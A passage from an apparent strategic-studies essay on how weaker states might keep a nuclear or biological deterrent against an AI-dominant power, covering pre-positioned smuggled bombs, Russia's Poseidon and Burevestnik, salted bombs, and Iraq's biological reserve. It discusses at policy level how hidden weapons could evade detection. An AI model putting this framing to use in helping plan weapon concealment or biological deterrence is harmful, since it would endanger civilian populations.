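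A dominant power could instead become too confident in its search. The *Texas National Security Review* essay warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily, and of swings between distrust and overconfidence when a technology is new. If an AI system reported a 99.9% chance of finding each of 20 weapons when the true figure was 95%, leaders would believe the chance that any survived was 2% when it was actually 64%.

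To be 95% confident that its system finds at least 99.8% of hidden weapons, a state would need about 1,500 realistic trials in a row without a miss. It could test the system on weapons hidden by its own forces, and an AI could probably help design thousands of trials. But its rival might hide weapons in ways those forces hadn't thought of.

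## Nuclear weapons smuggled in or placed in advance

Missile defences can't stop a nuclear weapon that arrives by ship or truck, or one that is already in the country. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, used this point to answer the idea of a perfect missile defence. A pre-positioned weapon, which the weaker state places in or near its target before a conflict begins, would survive a counterforce strike on that state's territory because it would be elsewhere. To remove the threat, the dominant power would have to catch the weapon at its own border or find it inside the country.

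### From Einstein's letter to Project Doorstop

The idea of delivering a nuclear weapon by boat predates the bomb itself. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the physicist Leó Szilárd, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that "a single bomb of this type, carried by boat and exploded in a port" might destroy the whole port (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*). The outbreak of war delayed the letter, and an economic adviser, Alexander Sachs, delivered it on 11 October (FDR Library, *Einstein Letter*, 2011). Einstein and Szilárd had a boat in mind because they suspected that the bomb would be too heavy for an aircraft, not because they were looking for a way around defences.

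At a closed hearing in December 1945, a senator asked Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, whether detectors could catch one being smuggled across the border. Oppenheimer offered little hope, saying that if someone hired him to search the cellars of Washington, "my most important tool would be a screwdriver to open the crates and look."

Air & Space Magazine's *Block That Bomb* describes how the US government tried to detect smuggled nuclear weapons. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the Truman administration approved a study of detection methods called Project Screwdriver. This led to Project Doorstop, which began putting secret radiation detectors at a few ports of entry in August 1954 and ran until 1970. As far as anyone outside the government knows, the detectors never found a bomb, though they did find uranium ore and quack medical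 devices containing radium. Investigators also spent more than a year on a story from two informants in Europe that Moscow planned to smuggle in eight bombs. During that investigation, the Coast Guard searched a Norwegian freighter but found only goat hair.

American planners in the 1950s worried that Moscow might want bombs already inside American cities and air bases before a first strike, since radar would reveal Soviet bombers on their way. The hidden bombs would explode just before the aircraft appeared. A weaker state would want a hidden weapon to deter an attack on itself, so it would have to keep the weapon in place for years, while a surprise attacker might need it there for only days or weeks.

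The planners expected Moscow to use very few bombs and to trust only senior officials with them. If the United States found even one, it would be justified in attacking the Soviet Union immediately. American intelligence analysts similarly concluded in the mid-1950s that the Soviet Union could smuggle in nuclear weapons, but that each additional weapon would increase the danger of exposure. They thought a spy, a defector or an accident was more likely than a detector to give the plan away.

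### Why states built missiles instead

*The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson 2009) summarises four American intelligence estimates, written between 1951 and 1970, of smuggled weapons. In 1960, the analysts called a clandestine Soviet attack "most unlikely" except as part of a general war that Moscow had deliberately started.

The CIA's *The Clandestine Introduction of Weapons of Mass Destruction into the US* (1968) gives the reasoning in more detail. By then the Soviet Union had a large missile force, so a few planted bombs would have added little. Planting them would also have risked losing the advantage of surprise and provoking an American attack. The analysts thought that if Soviet leaders waited until they feared an imminent American attack, they would have no time to get the weapons into place, but that if they acted earlier, they would have to keep the weapons in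 the United States indefinitely.

China was a better test, because in 1968 it had nuclear weapons but no way to hit the United States with them except by smuggling them in. The analysts recognised that Beijing might plant one to deter an American attack. They thought this unlikely, because China could not be sure of deterring the United States and discovery might bring a devastating strike.

China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 but did not deploy a missile that could reach most of the United States until about 1981. North Korea had a similar gap, between its first nuclear test in 2006 and its first intercontinental missile test in 2017. Both had a strong motive to plant a weapon, but there is no public evidence that either did. A successful operation would be secret, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody tried. But both governments' heavy spending on missiles suggests that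 they didn't consider a smuggled bomb a good substitute.

Those choices may be a poor guide to a world with a dominant power. China and North Korea could expect to have working missiles eventually, which they could keep at home under guard. A state that expected its missiles to fail wouldn't have that alternative. A planted weapon was a marginal addition to the Soviet arsenal in 1968, but it might be such a state's entire deterrent. The gain would be much larger, although the risk would be just as great.

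### Keeping control of a weapon abroad

A government that leaves a nuclear weapon in another country has to decide whether to guard it. Guards might defect, be arrested or act without orders. If nobody guards the weapon, a thief or a building worker might find it, and its owner can't be sure that it still works. A lock that needs a code from home reduces the danger of unauthorised use, but the weapon is useless if an attack kills the people who hold the code.

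Accidents are also harder to handle abroad. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Richelson notes that both crashes led to extensive searches. The United States could search openly because the host governments were allies. A weaker state could not respond to an accident in its opponent's territory without admitting that the weapon was there.

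The Soviet Union's experience of hiding non-nuclear equipment abroad was discouraging, because one man with access to the files exposed sites in more than one country after decades of secrecy. Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist for the KGB, the Soviet security service, defected to Britain in 1992 with notes on buried caches of radios and weapons in Western Europe. The Swiss and Belgian authorities later dug up some of them. One Swiss cache had a booby trap, which exploded when police fired a water cannon at it.

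More weapons would improve the chance that one survived, as in the earlier survival formula, but they would also make discovery more likely. Suppose that the dominant power has a chance e of finding each planted weapon in any year. With n weapons in place for t years, and independent discoveries, the chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − e)^(n × t)

If e is 2%, a single weapon has an 18% chance of discovery over ten years. With ten weapons, the dominant power has an 87% chance of finding at least one. The weaker state would almost certainly have a weapon left, but it would probably also have caused the crisis it was trying to prevent. Discovery is a much less serious problem for a missile hidden at home, because rivals expect each other to have missiles and finding a launcher doesn't usually start a war.

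The weaker state must also let its opponent know about the threat, since a planted weapon that nobody suspects can't deter anyone. But announcing the weapon invites a search and perhaps an attack, and the announcement would have to stand out from false ones. In May 1974, someone sent a letter threatening to explode a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the government paid $200,000. The hurried response led to the creation of the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, scientists and technicians who could look for a hidden device. By 1996, the team had evaluated more than 100 nuclear extortion threats and other incidents, and only about a dozen had required it to deploy.

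The weaker state also cannot be certain that the dominant power would blame the right country. In 1970, American analysts considered whether China might try to start a crisis or a war between the superpowers by planting a weapon built to look Soviet. If several weaker states faced the same dominant power, any of them might be punished for another's weapon.

### Operation Spiderweb

The best recent example of placing weapons in advance involved conventional weapons. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with short-range drones that its security service had hidden in trucks nearby. Some of the trucks were as far from Ukraine as the Amur region, on the Chinese border. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine had used 117 drones and spent just over 18 months preparing the operation.

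The two sides disagree about the damage. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, and Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) reports Ukrainian assessments that at least ten bombers were beyond repair. American officials estimated soon after the attack that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Russia's deputy foreign minister said the aircraft were damaged and would return to service.

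The operation shows that a weaker state can work inside a hostile country for more than a year, despite powerful security services, and then strike several distant places at once. It also shows that a nuclear power's threats may not prevent such an attack. Russia had said in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, but it responded to this one with a conventional attack on Kyiv, using 400 drones and 40 missiles.

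Ukraine's drone attack on Russian aircraft is much weaker evidence that a state could plant a nuclear weapon than that it could smuggle in drones. Ukraine used cheap drones and ordinary trucks, so it could lose some of them and still succeed. Even by its own count, 117 drones hit only 41 aircraft. A state with one or two smuggled nuclear devices couldn't accept a similar failure rate. Russia and Ukraine were also already at war, so if police had opened one of the trucks, they would have disrupted part of the operation without starting a new conflict.

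Ukraine also wanted surprise rather than deterrence, so it could keep everything secret until it attacked. A deterrent has to remain in place after the opponent learns that it may exist. For Operation Spiderweb to resemble one, Ukraine would have had to tell Moscow about the drones and then keep them hidden for another ten years while Russia searched.

This method can also favour the stronger side. Less than two weeks later, Israel opened its attack on Iran partly with drones that its intelligence service had smuggled into the country, and used them against air defences and missile launchers. A dominant power with better intelligence could do the same to a weaker state's remaining forces.

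### The cost of checking cargo

The United States now screens arriving cargo for radiation on a far larger scale than Project Doorstop did, but official auditors have repeatedly criticised how it buys and tests the equipment. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Department of Homeland Security had tested a new generation of detectors with methods that overstated their performance. The department later abandoned the programme after spending more than $200 million.

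Emergency searches have had similar trouble. In October 1994, the Nuclear Emergency Search Team joined the FBI and other agencies in an exercise in New Orleans to find and disable devices hidden by a fictional terrorist group. In January 1995, Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the senior Energy Department official responsible for the team, questioned the integrity and credibility of the exercise and asked for an assessment of the whole programme. The official report, dated February 1995, was still positive. These episodes matter for a dominant power that wants to rely on its defences, because an agency that tests its own system has an incentive to make the test easy.

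In 2007, Congress required every US-bound shipping container to be scanned at a foreign port by 2012, but successive administrations have postponed the deadline. In 2016, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that full compliance would cost $22–32 billion over ten years. Even the higher figure is about $3.2 billion a year, or 0.4% of American defence spending of $800 billion. A government that seriously feared a smuggled bomb could afford this, and it would cost about as much as the orbital interceptors that Pimpale proposes. Avoiding trade delays and getting foreign ports to cooperate would probably be harder than funding the scans.

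### What AI would change

AI could reduce those delays by making fewer false alarms. Suppose a country receives ten million containers a year and its scanners wrongly flag 1% of them. Inspectors would have to examine 100,000 containers, or about 270 a day. If AI cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, they would examine only about 27 a day. Alternatively, they could keep their old workload and make the system much more sensitive. Air & Space Magazine reports that airports already use AI to interpret three-dimensional scans of luggage, which makes weapons easier to spot and reduces the need for hand searches.

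The larger change would probably come from tracking people. Iraq's missile crews and Hamas's hostage-takers hid on territory where they had local support and the searcher had limited access. Anyone looking after a planted weapon would live in the dominant power's country, among its cameras, banks and telephone networks. An AI system could compare years of travel, property and payment records to look for people whose lives didn't fit their stated purpose. A democracy might refuse to watch its residents so closely in ordinary times, but a credible nuclear threat could quickly make it willing to.

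Better border screening cannot stop a weapon that is already inside the country. A weaker state therefore has a reason to act before its rival's surveillance improves. But this makes the timing problem from 1968 worse. If the state acts early, while its ordinary missiles still work, it risks a war for a weapon it doesn't yet need and may have to hide for decades. If it waits until its missiles no longer deter, it has to get the weapon past the improved surveillance.

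The lack of any known precedent also works against the weaker state, because leaders who begin by thinking a planted bomb unlikely would find an empty search reassuring and might attack when a weapon was there. Suppose that the dominant power has neutralised every other means of retaliation and its leaders see a 10% chance that their rival has a usable weapon hidden in their country. That is enough to deter them in the earlier example of an attack to overthrow a government, where the threshold is 4%. If they then order a search that has a 90% chance of finding such a weapon, and it finds nothing, their estimate should fall to about 1%, which is too low to deter them. Even a search with a 65% chance of success would bring the estimate just below the threshold.

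## Poseidon, Burevestnik and other weapons built to get around defences

A weaker state can also keep its nuclear weapons at home and build vehicles that travel where interceptors can't reach them. Russia has spent years on two of these: Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Neither appears to be in service yet. Both belong to a long line of Soviet and Russian responses to American missile defences, usually ones the United States had planned but not built.

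### Forty years of replies

In 1983, President Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete. One 1987 plan called for 10,000 small interceptors in orbit. According to Pimpale, Soviet replies were largely "asymmetric", meaning they aimed to get past the American defences rather than copy them. Soviet engineers developed missiles with shorter engine burns, which gave orbital weapons less chance to hit them during launch. American designers then had to plan to destroy warheads later in flight as well. The Soviet Union also began work on a glide vehicle that could manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, where its path would be hard to predict.

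The United States cancelled the orbital interceptors in 1993. Russia kept working on the glide vehicle anyway and declared it operational, under the name Avangard, in December 2019. Glide vehicles are heavy, so a missile can carry fewer of them than ordinary warheads. Pimpale notes that Russia's Sarmat missile can carry either 16 ordinary warheads or three Avangards.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred both superpowers from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush took the United States out of it in June 2002, arguing that it kept the country from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue states". The American missile defence system that followed began operating in 2004 and has the 44 ground-based interceptors described earlier. If each had its own target and a 55% chance of hitting it, they would stop about 24 warheads, while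 Russia deploys more than 1,500. Russian leaders worried more about what the system might become than about its current size, and about facing even a small defence after an American first strike had destroyed most of their missiles.

In March 2018, President Vladimir Putin presented five new weapons, including Avangard, Poseidon and Burevestnik, and blamed them on the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. One animation in his speech showed warheads falling on what looked like Florida. Alvina Ahmed (2025), in *On the Horizon*, a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, writes that the weapons are mainly meant to counter American precision weapons and evade missile defences. Russia has since used one of the five, the Kinzhal missile, with conventional warheads in Ukraine, and Ukrainian crews have shot some down with American Patriot interceptors.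 Ahmed finds that Russia's new missiles have brought it little tactical benefit there, which is a reason to doubt Russian claims about Poseidon and Burevestnik, neither of which has been used in combat.

The newest American plan is Golden Dome, which President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and be working before his term ended in January 2029. It was still under development in the second half of 2026, and Pimpale notes that the number of orbital interceptors isn't public. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that an orbital layer able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years, while Pimpale estimated $20 billion for a far larger fleet.

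Russian commentators already present Burevestnik as an answer to Golden Dome. Мулько (2026), in *Эксперт отметил роль ракеты "Буревестник" в обеспечении стратегического баланса*, quotes Igor Korotchenko, editor of a Russian defence magazine, who argued on state media that a low-flying missile would pass beneath defences concentrated in orbit. But Trump's order also covers cruise missiles, so Golden Dome is supposed to include defences closer to the ground. The order does not mention underwater drones. Russia could also attack the orbital layer directly, for instance with a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

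### Burevestnik

Defences against long-range missiles detect a hot, bright launch and then predict the missile's path through space. Burevestnik would avoid them by flying low in the atmosphere. Its reactor is supposed to let it fly far enough to go around radars and approach from an unexpected direction. The United States worked on a similar missile, Project Pluto, and ran its reactor on the ground for five minutes in 1964. It then abandoned the project as too risky, according to Scientific American's *Here's How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works*.

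By 2019, Russia had tested the Burevestnik missile at least 13 times, and American intelligence and Western analysts counted only two tests as even partly successful, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). In August 2019, an explosion at the Nyonoksa test site in northern Russia killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Two more people, reportedly soldiers, died later, probably of radiation sickness. Radiation levels rose sharply for a time in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Outside experts widely believe that the victims were trying to recover a Burevestnik reactor from the sea.

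Putin has announced success with the Burevestnik missile more than once. In October 2023, he said Russia had tested it. Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) reported that many Western experts were sceptical. In October 2025, Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the General Staff, told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Putin then declared testing complete and ordered preparations for deployment. Yet in August 2026, tracking aircraft and support ships again gathered around the Arctic test site, a pattern that the Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen associated with new flight tests.

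The 2025 flight was probably real. In *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), Jake Hecla and R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimate the missile's size from Russian videos, model how it could fly, and conclude that it flies slower than sound and probably uses a nuclear turbojet. Central Florida Public Media's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026) puts their speed estimate at about 925 kilometres per hour (575 miles per hour). The distance and duration Gerasimov claimed imply about 930 kilometres per hour, so they are at least consistent with each other.

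Hecla pointed out that armed forces routinely shoot down cruise missiles, and saw no reason why Burevestnik would be much harder to stop. He also expects its exhaust to be radioactive, which would endanger the Russians who test it. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, called the weapon "kind of useless". Their judgement is convincing for a defended city or base. Guarding every approach to a large country is harder, because radars on the ground can't see a low-flying missile until it is fairly close. But a dominant power could fill that gap with cheap sensors, and a missile that needs ten hours to cross 9,000 kilometres gives the defender plenty of time to look for it.

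Even an unreliable missile might deter an attacker that had no defence against it. In the example of the overthrown government, the weaker state needed a 4% chance of keeping a usable weapon. A single Burevestnik would exceed that threshold if it were certain to survive the first strike and had a 15% chance of working, roughly the rate of partial success in the early tests. An air defence that stopped four missiles out of five would reduce the chance to 3%, so the weaker state would need a second missile or a better one.

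### Poseidon

Poseidon would avoid missile defences by travelling underwater. The idea of a giant nuclear torpedo dates from the 1950s, when Soviet planners considered it as a way to deliver warheads too heavy for their missiles. The modern version would cross an ocean on nuclear power and explode near a coastal city. It is meant for retaliation, since it would take three or four days to travel 10,000 kilometres at its top speed, which Russian experts put at 110 to 130 kilometres per hour.

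In late October 2025, Putin claimed that Russia had for the first time launched a Poseidon from a submarine and started its reactor. He said only that the reactor ran for "a certain period of time", and did not say how far the drone went. No independent evidence has emerged that Poseidon can cross an ocean.

Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, reports that the *Khabarovsk*, the submarine that will carry Poseidon, first went to sea on 17 August 2026. Its builders began work in July 2014, and the navy had expected it in 2020. A second submarine of the class is under construction, and a third may not have been started. The older submarine *Belgorod* has carried Poseidon for tests.

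Russian experts expect the navy to receive the *Khabarovsk* within a year or two and to have Poseidons on patrol before 2030, according to comments to *Izvestia* relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026). One of them, Dmitry Boltenkov, said that only certain torpedoes could catch a Poseidon, and only with great luck. He also claimed that it could wait motionless in the ocean for an order and that its explosion would cause a tsunami that destroyed everything along an enemy's coast. Nobody outside Russia has been able to verify these claims.

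Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible of Russia's means of retaliation. It can reach only coastal targets, so a defender could put sonar near its most valuable coastal cities and wait. He thinks ordinary torpedoes could then destroy it. He adds that any state able to find enough missile submarines for a disarming strike could use the same methods to find Poseidon.

The coastal limit makes the defender's job easier but does little to reduce the damage the weapon threatens. About 40% of Americans live in coastal counties, and a weaker state needs to threaten only one large city. The drone's speed is also a problem for the defender. Pimpale accepts, for the sake of argument, a Russian claim of 100 knots, much faster than ordinary torpedoes. A torpedo already waiting in the drone's path wouldn't have to chase it, but the defender would have to detect the drone early enough and have torpedoes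 in the right place.

Depth supports Pimpale's side of the argument. Nilsen reports a maximum operating depth of 1,000 metres, which might put Poseidon beyond the reach of ordinary anti-submarine weapons in the open ocean. But the water near most coastal cities is much shallower, so a drone that had to approach one would lose this protection.

The number of submarines may matter more than any of this. The *Khabarovsk* can reportedly carry six Poseidons. If it had a 10% chance of surviving a first strike, and the coastal defences had an independent 90% chance of stopping each drone, the chance that at least one reached its target would be 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁶), or about 4.7%. That is just enough to deter the attack in the earlier example. If the defences had a 95% chance of stopping each drone, the result would drop to 2.6%, which is not enough. With only two or three submarines able to carry Poseidon,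 and those often in port, Russia would have very few hidden at sea.

But these chances are not really independent. Pimpale's last argument assumes that a state good enough to find the submarines could also find the drones, while Poseidon matters only if that state has missed a submarine. If it missed one because of a flaw in its sonar, the same flaw might hide the drones. If its defences therefore had only a 50% chance of stopping each drone, at least one of the six would almost certainly get through, and the overall chance would be close to 10%. A dominant power would therefore want coastal defences that worked differently from the sensors it had used to plan the first strike.

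Leaving Poseidons on the seabed, as Boltenkov suggested, would remove the dependence on submarines but bring back several problems of pre-positioned weapons. The order to attack would have to reach a drone deep underwater after the country's leaders had been attacked, and nobody would be there to guard or repair the drone. The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which Russia has joined, bans placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor outside a state's own coastal waters. Another country that found a drone could recover, study and publicise it, although this would be less likely to start a war than the discovery of a bomb in a city.

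### Bombs set off at home

A state that had lost confidence in every delivery route might threaten to explode salted bombs on its own territory. These nuclear weapons are designed to produce especially heavy fallout, some of which the wind would carry abroad. The physicist Leó Szilárd described such a weapon in a 1950 radio discussion as a warning about where the arms race might lead. A few years later, Edward Teller proposed a bomb, codenamed Sundial, so large that its planned delivery method was reportedly "Backyard". There is no public evidence that any state has built a weapon for this purpose. Goldstein and Salib's idea of detonating a stockpile in place relies on nuclear winter instead of fallout.

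Pimpale thinks such bombs might deter even a state with a large AI lead. Interceptors would be useless because only the fallout would travel to the target. He estimates that the bombs might kill tens of thousands to millions of people in the dominant power's country, depending on the number of bombs and how well people protected themselves. Even well-protected people might have to stay indoors and eat unpleasant food for a long time, which he compares to the Covid-19 pandemic.

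His reasons for doubt are stronger. Most fallout lands near the explosion. In 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat roughly 130 kilometres away, but Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometres apart. The weaker state would certainly kill many of its own people but might only disrupt life in its opponent's country. The bombs would also have to sit at fixed sites, where a surprise attack might destroy them before anyone could set them off.

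Announcing the weapon would give the dominant power time to prepare. Pimpale cites the strategist Herman Kahn, who proposed in 1960 that a contaminated country should grade its food by radioactivity, keep the cleanest for children and pregnant women, and sell some of the rest only to older people. A rich country with several years' warning could also store food and build shelters. The threat would therefore weaken over time, and making the bombs more powerful to compensate would start another arms race.

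Neighbouring countries would be in danger through no fault of their own, so they would have good reason to impose sanctions or help the dominant power find the bombs. This would be especially serious for a state that depended on a neighbour, as North Korea does on China. People living near the sites might also object. Pimpale compares this to the opposition that stopped the US government from storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, though he thinks China could suppress such protests.

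Whether the threat deters depends mainly on how much harm would reach the dominant power. If the bombs had a 50% chance of surviving an attack, and the government had a 10% chance of using them despite the harm to its own people, damage of 5,000 units to the dominant power would give it an expected loss of 250. That is enough to deter the attack in the earlier example, where the attacker gained 100. If shelters and food stocks cut the damage to 500 units, the expected loss would be only 25. The 10% may also be too high, since a government that survived the attack would usually still have something to lose, and one that did not might be unable to give the order.

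### How quickly a weaker state can reply

Russia has developed new ways to deliver nuclear weapons despite having a much smaller economy than the United States. A weaker state can try to get around defences instead of matching each interceptor with another missile. This option would be especially valuable if AI made ordinary missiles more expensive to build than to intercept. Russia began building the *Khabarovsk* more than ten years before Trump ordered Golden Dome, because it could see where American missile defence might lead.

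Even so, the *Khabarovsk* took 12 years from the start of construction to its first voyage, and its main weapon is still being tested. If a dominant power needed only the two to five years that Pimpale estimates, a rival that began a similar submarine on the same day would first send it to sea at least seven years too late. Russia also inherited the Soviet Union's submarine yards and reactor designers, which most weaker states lack. North Korea said in 2023 that it had tested its own underwater nuclear drone, but South Korea's military thought the claim was exaggerated.

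The American response to Poseidon and Burevestnik is a poor guide to how an AI-dominant power would respond to such weapons. The United States had not automated its military research, and it had little reason to hurry, because Russia's ordinary missiles could have destroyed its cities even if it had stopped every Poseidon. A dominant power that had already neutralised a weaker state's ordinary missiles would gain far more from blocking that state's last means of retaliation, and could put most of its effort into doing so. AI might design a coastal sonar network in months, although ships would still have to lay it. The weaker state would therefore do better to have several new ways of delivering warheads well into development before its ordinary missiles stopped working.

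## Biological weapons as a deterrent

A state that can't build anything like Poseidon or Burevestnik might turn to biological weapons, which officials and journalists have long called the "poor man's atomic bomb". *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) finds that the phrase caught on in the American government in the 1960s. President-elect George H. W. Bush used it in 1989, when American officials were warning that as many as two dozen countries, mostly in the developing world, had or wanted chemical or biological weapons. The label implies that poor states can easily get such weapons and that the weapons would deter an enemy much as nuclear ones do.

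In 2002, the political scientist Susan Martin argued that biological weapons would let even small states deter great powers from intervening against them, and that this "biological revolution" would reach more countries than the nuclear one had. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) rejects her conclusion but provides much of the evidence for it. It accepts that a biological attack could, under the right conditions, kill as many people as a nuclear weapon. American intelligence estimated that Iraq's entire biological programme cost $100–200 million. The United States spent over $250 million in six years vaccinating its troops against a single threat, and by January 2003 only 83,000 of its 2.4 million service members had completed the course.

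A biological programme is also easy to hide, as the Soviet and Iraqi ones showed, and the weapon doesn't need a missile. In 1993, a US congressional agency estimated that more than 100 countries had the technical capacity to develop biological weapons. They appeal to a weaker state mainly because they improve the chance that some means of retaliation would survive a first strike.

### Uncertain effects

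Koblentz's main objection is that biological weapons can't assure the unacceptable damage that a strategic deterrent requires. Nuclear tests showed fairly precisely what a nuclear explosion does, but nobody can run a comparable test of a biological attack, whose effects are slow and variable. An aggressor can wait for favourable conditions, but a retaliating state may be unable to choose when or where it attacks. When President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, he similarly cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

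This objection is weaker than it looks because Koblentz takes his standard from the Cold War, when each superpower wanted to be certain of destroying the other. Residual retaliation can deter an attack with much less certainty. In the earlier example, an attack to overthrow a government is worth 100 units to the dominant power. Suppose the weaker state has an 80% chance of keeping a biological weapon and, if it does, a 50% chance of using it. Using it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as losing a city (5,000 units) and a 90% chance of causing an outbreak that doctors contain after 50 units of damage. The average damage is 545 units, so the expected loss from attacking is about 218, more than twice the gain. The threat deters the attack until the chance of a catastrophe falls to about 4%.

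Contagion weakens the threat more, because a disease that spreads between people may return to the country that released it. A poor country would probably suffer more than a rich one. In the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021. If leaders' fear of an epidemic at home cut the chance of use from 50% to 20%, the expected loss in the example would fall to about 87 units, and the dominant power would attack. This argument doesn't apply to agents that don't spread from person to person.

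Using a biological weapon would also turn other countries against the user. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans using such weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans possessing them. Koblentz thinks even a state defending itself would hesitate to use them for fear of losing its allies, though he notes that a state expecting no outside help may feel less restrained. An isolated state facing a dominant power could well be in that position. But its neighbours might catch the disease too, which would give them a strong reason to help find the weapon before anyone used it.

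### Revealing a weapon that depends on surprise

Revealing a biological weapon weakens it more than revealing a nuclear one, because an opponent that knows which biological weapon it faces can prepare vaccines, drugs and hospitals. The weaker state therefore has to choose between describing its weapon, which helps the opponent prepare, and keeping it secret, which deters nobody. Biberman (2021), in *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare*, expects states without nuclear weapons to be the most likely to reveal a biological capability, because they need the deterrence most.

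The historical record doesn't support that prediction so far. According to Koblentz, North Korea reportedly behaved aggressively in the late 1960s because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would deter a strong American response. The United States, which didn't know about the weapons, reacted forcefully. North Korea's leaders then moderated their behaviour and reconsidered the weapons' value as a deterrent.

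A state that announced a biological weapon might be blamed for outbreaks it did not cause. The Nautilus Institute's *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* warns that governments might mistake a natural outbreak for an attack, with a risk of nuclear escalation. Even without an announced threat, Chinese officials suggested during the Covid-19 pandemic that the virus might have come from an American army laboratory. Koblentz adds that a third party could use a biological weapon to frame someone else, as with a planted bomb.

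### Iraq's secret reserve

Iraq is the best-documented case of a weaker state preparing biological retaliation against a much stronger enemy. It had used chemical weapons openly in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and Saddam Hussein threatened to use weapons of mass destruction against Israel if the American-led coalition attacked him, but he kept his biological weapons secret. In 1995, Iraq admitted to UN inspectors that it had prepared 25 missile warheads and 166 bombs for biological agents.

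During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq held back some of its mobile missiles, armed with chemical and biological warheads, as a strategic reserve. Koblentz reports that the missiles' commanders had advance authority to launch if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or they lost contact with the leadership there. Saddam apparently regarded such weapons as a last resort. Asked about fitting chemical warheads to missiles, he agreed "only in case we are obliged and there is a great necessity", according to a transcript quoted in Trench Art's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*. A memoir by an Iraqi missile commander, released by the CIA, describes late-night planning in early January 1991 for carrying out a presidential launch order.

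Israel and the United States did not learn of the reserve until Iraqi officials revealed it in 1995, so the threat to use it could not have influenced them during the war. The order also risked a mistaken launch. Coalition bombing wrecked much of Iraq's command network, and a commander who lost contact as a result might have concluded that he had permission to launch, even though the coalition had no plan to take Baghdad.

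Iraq fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities, all with conventional warheads, and historians still dispute why it didn't use chemical or biological weapons. Many Americans and Israelis credit their own countries' threats. Shortly before the coalition attacked, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister that the United States had the means to take revenge if Iraq used these weapons. Others think that Saddam feared the coalition would respond by overthrowing him, or that the weapons didn't work.

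The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) summarises a talk by David Palkki, who studied records that American forces captured in 2003. Palkki argued that even together these explanations were not enough. Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons whether or not he used chemical or biological weapons, and he had believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to remove him. In January 1991, Hussein Kamel, the weapons chief who later defected, told him that all his chemical and biological weapons were ready.

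Although Kamel's assurance is good evidence of what Saddam believed, it is poor evidence that the weapons worked. Amatzia Baram, speaking at the same event, said that Saddam's advisers thought their survival depended on never giving him bad news. UN inspectors who later examined the special warheads considered them primitive.

Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, also used the captured records and concluded that American and Israeli threats played only a minor role. In his account, Saddam planned to use unconventional weapons against Israel under certain conditions, which never arose. Golov cautions that the records are incomplete, because Saddam told his staff not to document secret projects and later had a committee destroy papers about these weapons. His explanation still fits the known launch orders, which applied to a nuclear attack on Baghdad or the loss of its leaders. The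 coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, and neither condition was met.

Saddam came to believe that his weapons had kept the coalition out of Baghdad, according to the American-led team that questioned him and his officials after 2003. He may have been right, since American commanders worried about Iraqi biological weapons even though they did not know about the reserve. But the coalition had gone to war to free Kuwait, and its Arab members had not agreed to anything more. At most, Iraq's weapons helped protect its government but did not help it keep Kuwait, as the middle position would predict.

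The 2003 invasion of Iraq counts against biological deterrence. American leaders were wrongly certain that Iraq had biological weapons but still invaded to overthrow its government. They vaccinated more than 500,000 soldiers and military health workers against a disease they feared Iraq might use. But Iraq's missiles couldn't reach the United States, so American leaders may have expected the worst harm to fall on protected troops. A threat to American cities might have worried them more.

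### Do states treat biological weapons as a substitute?

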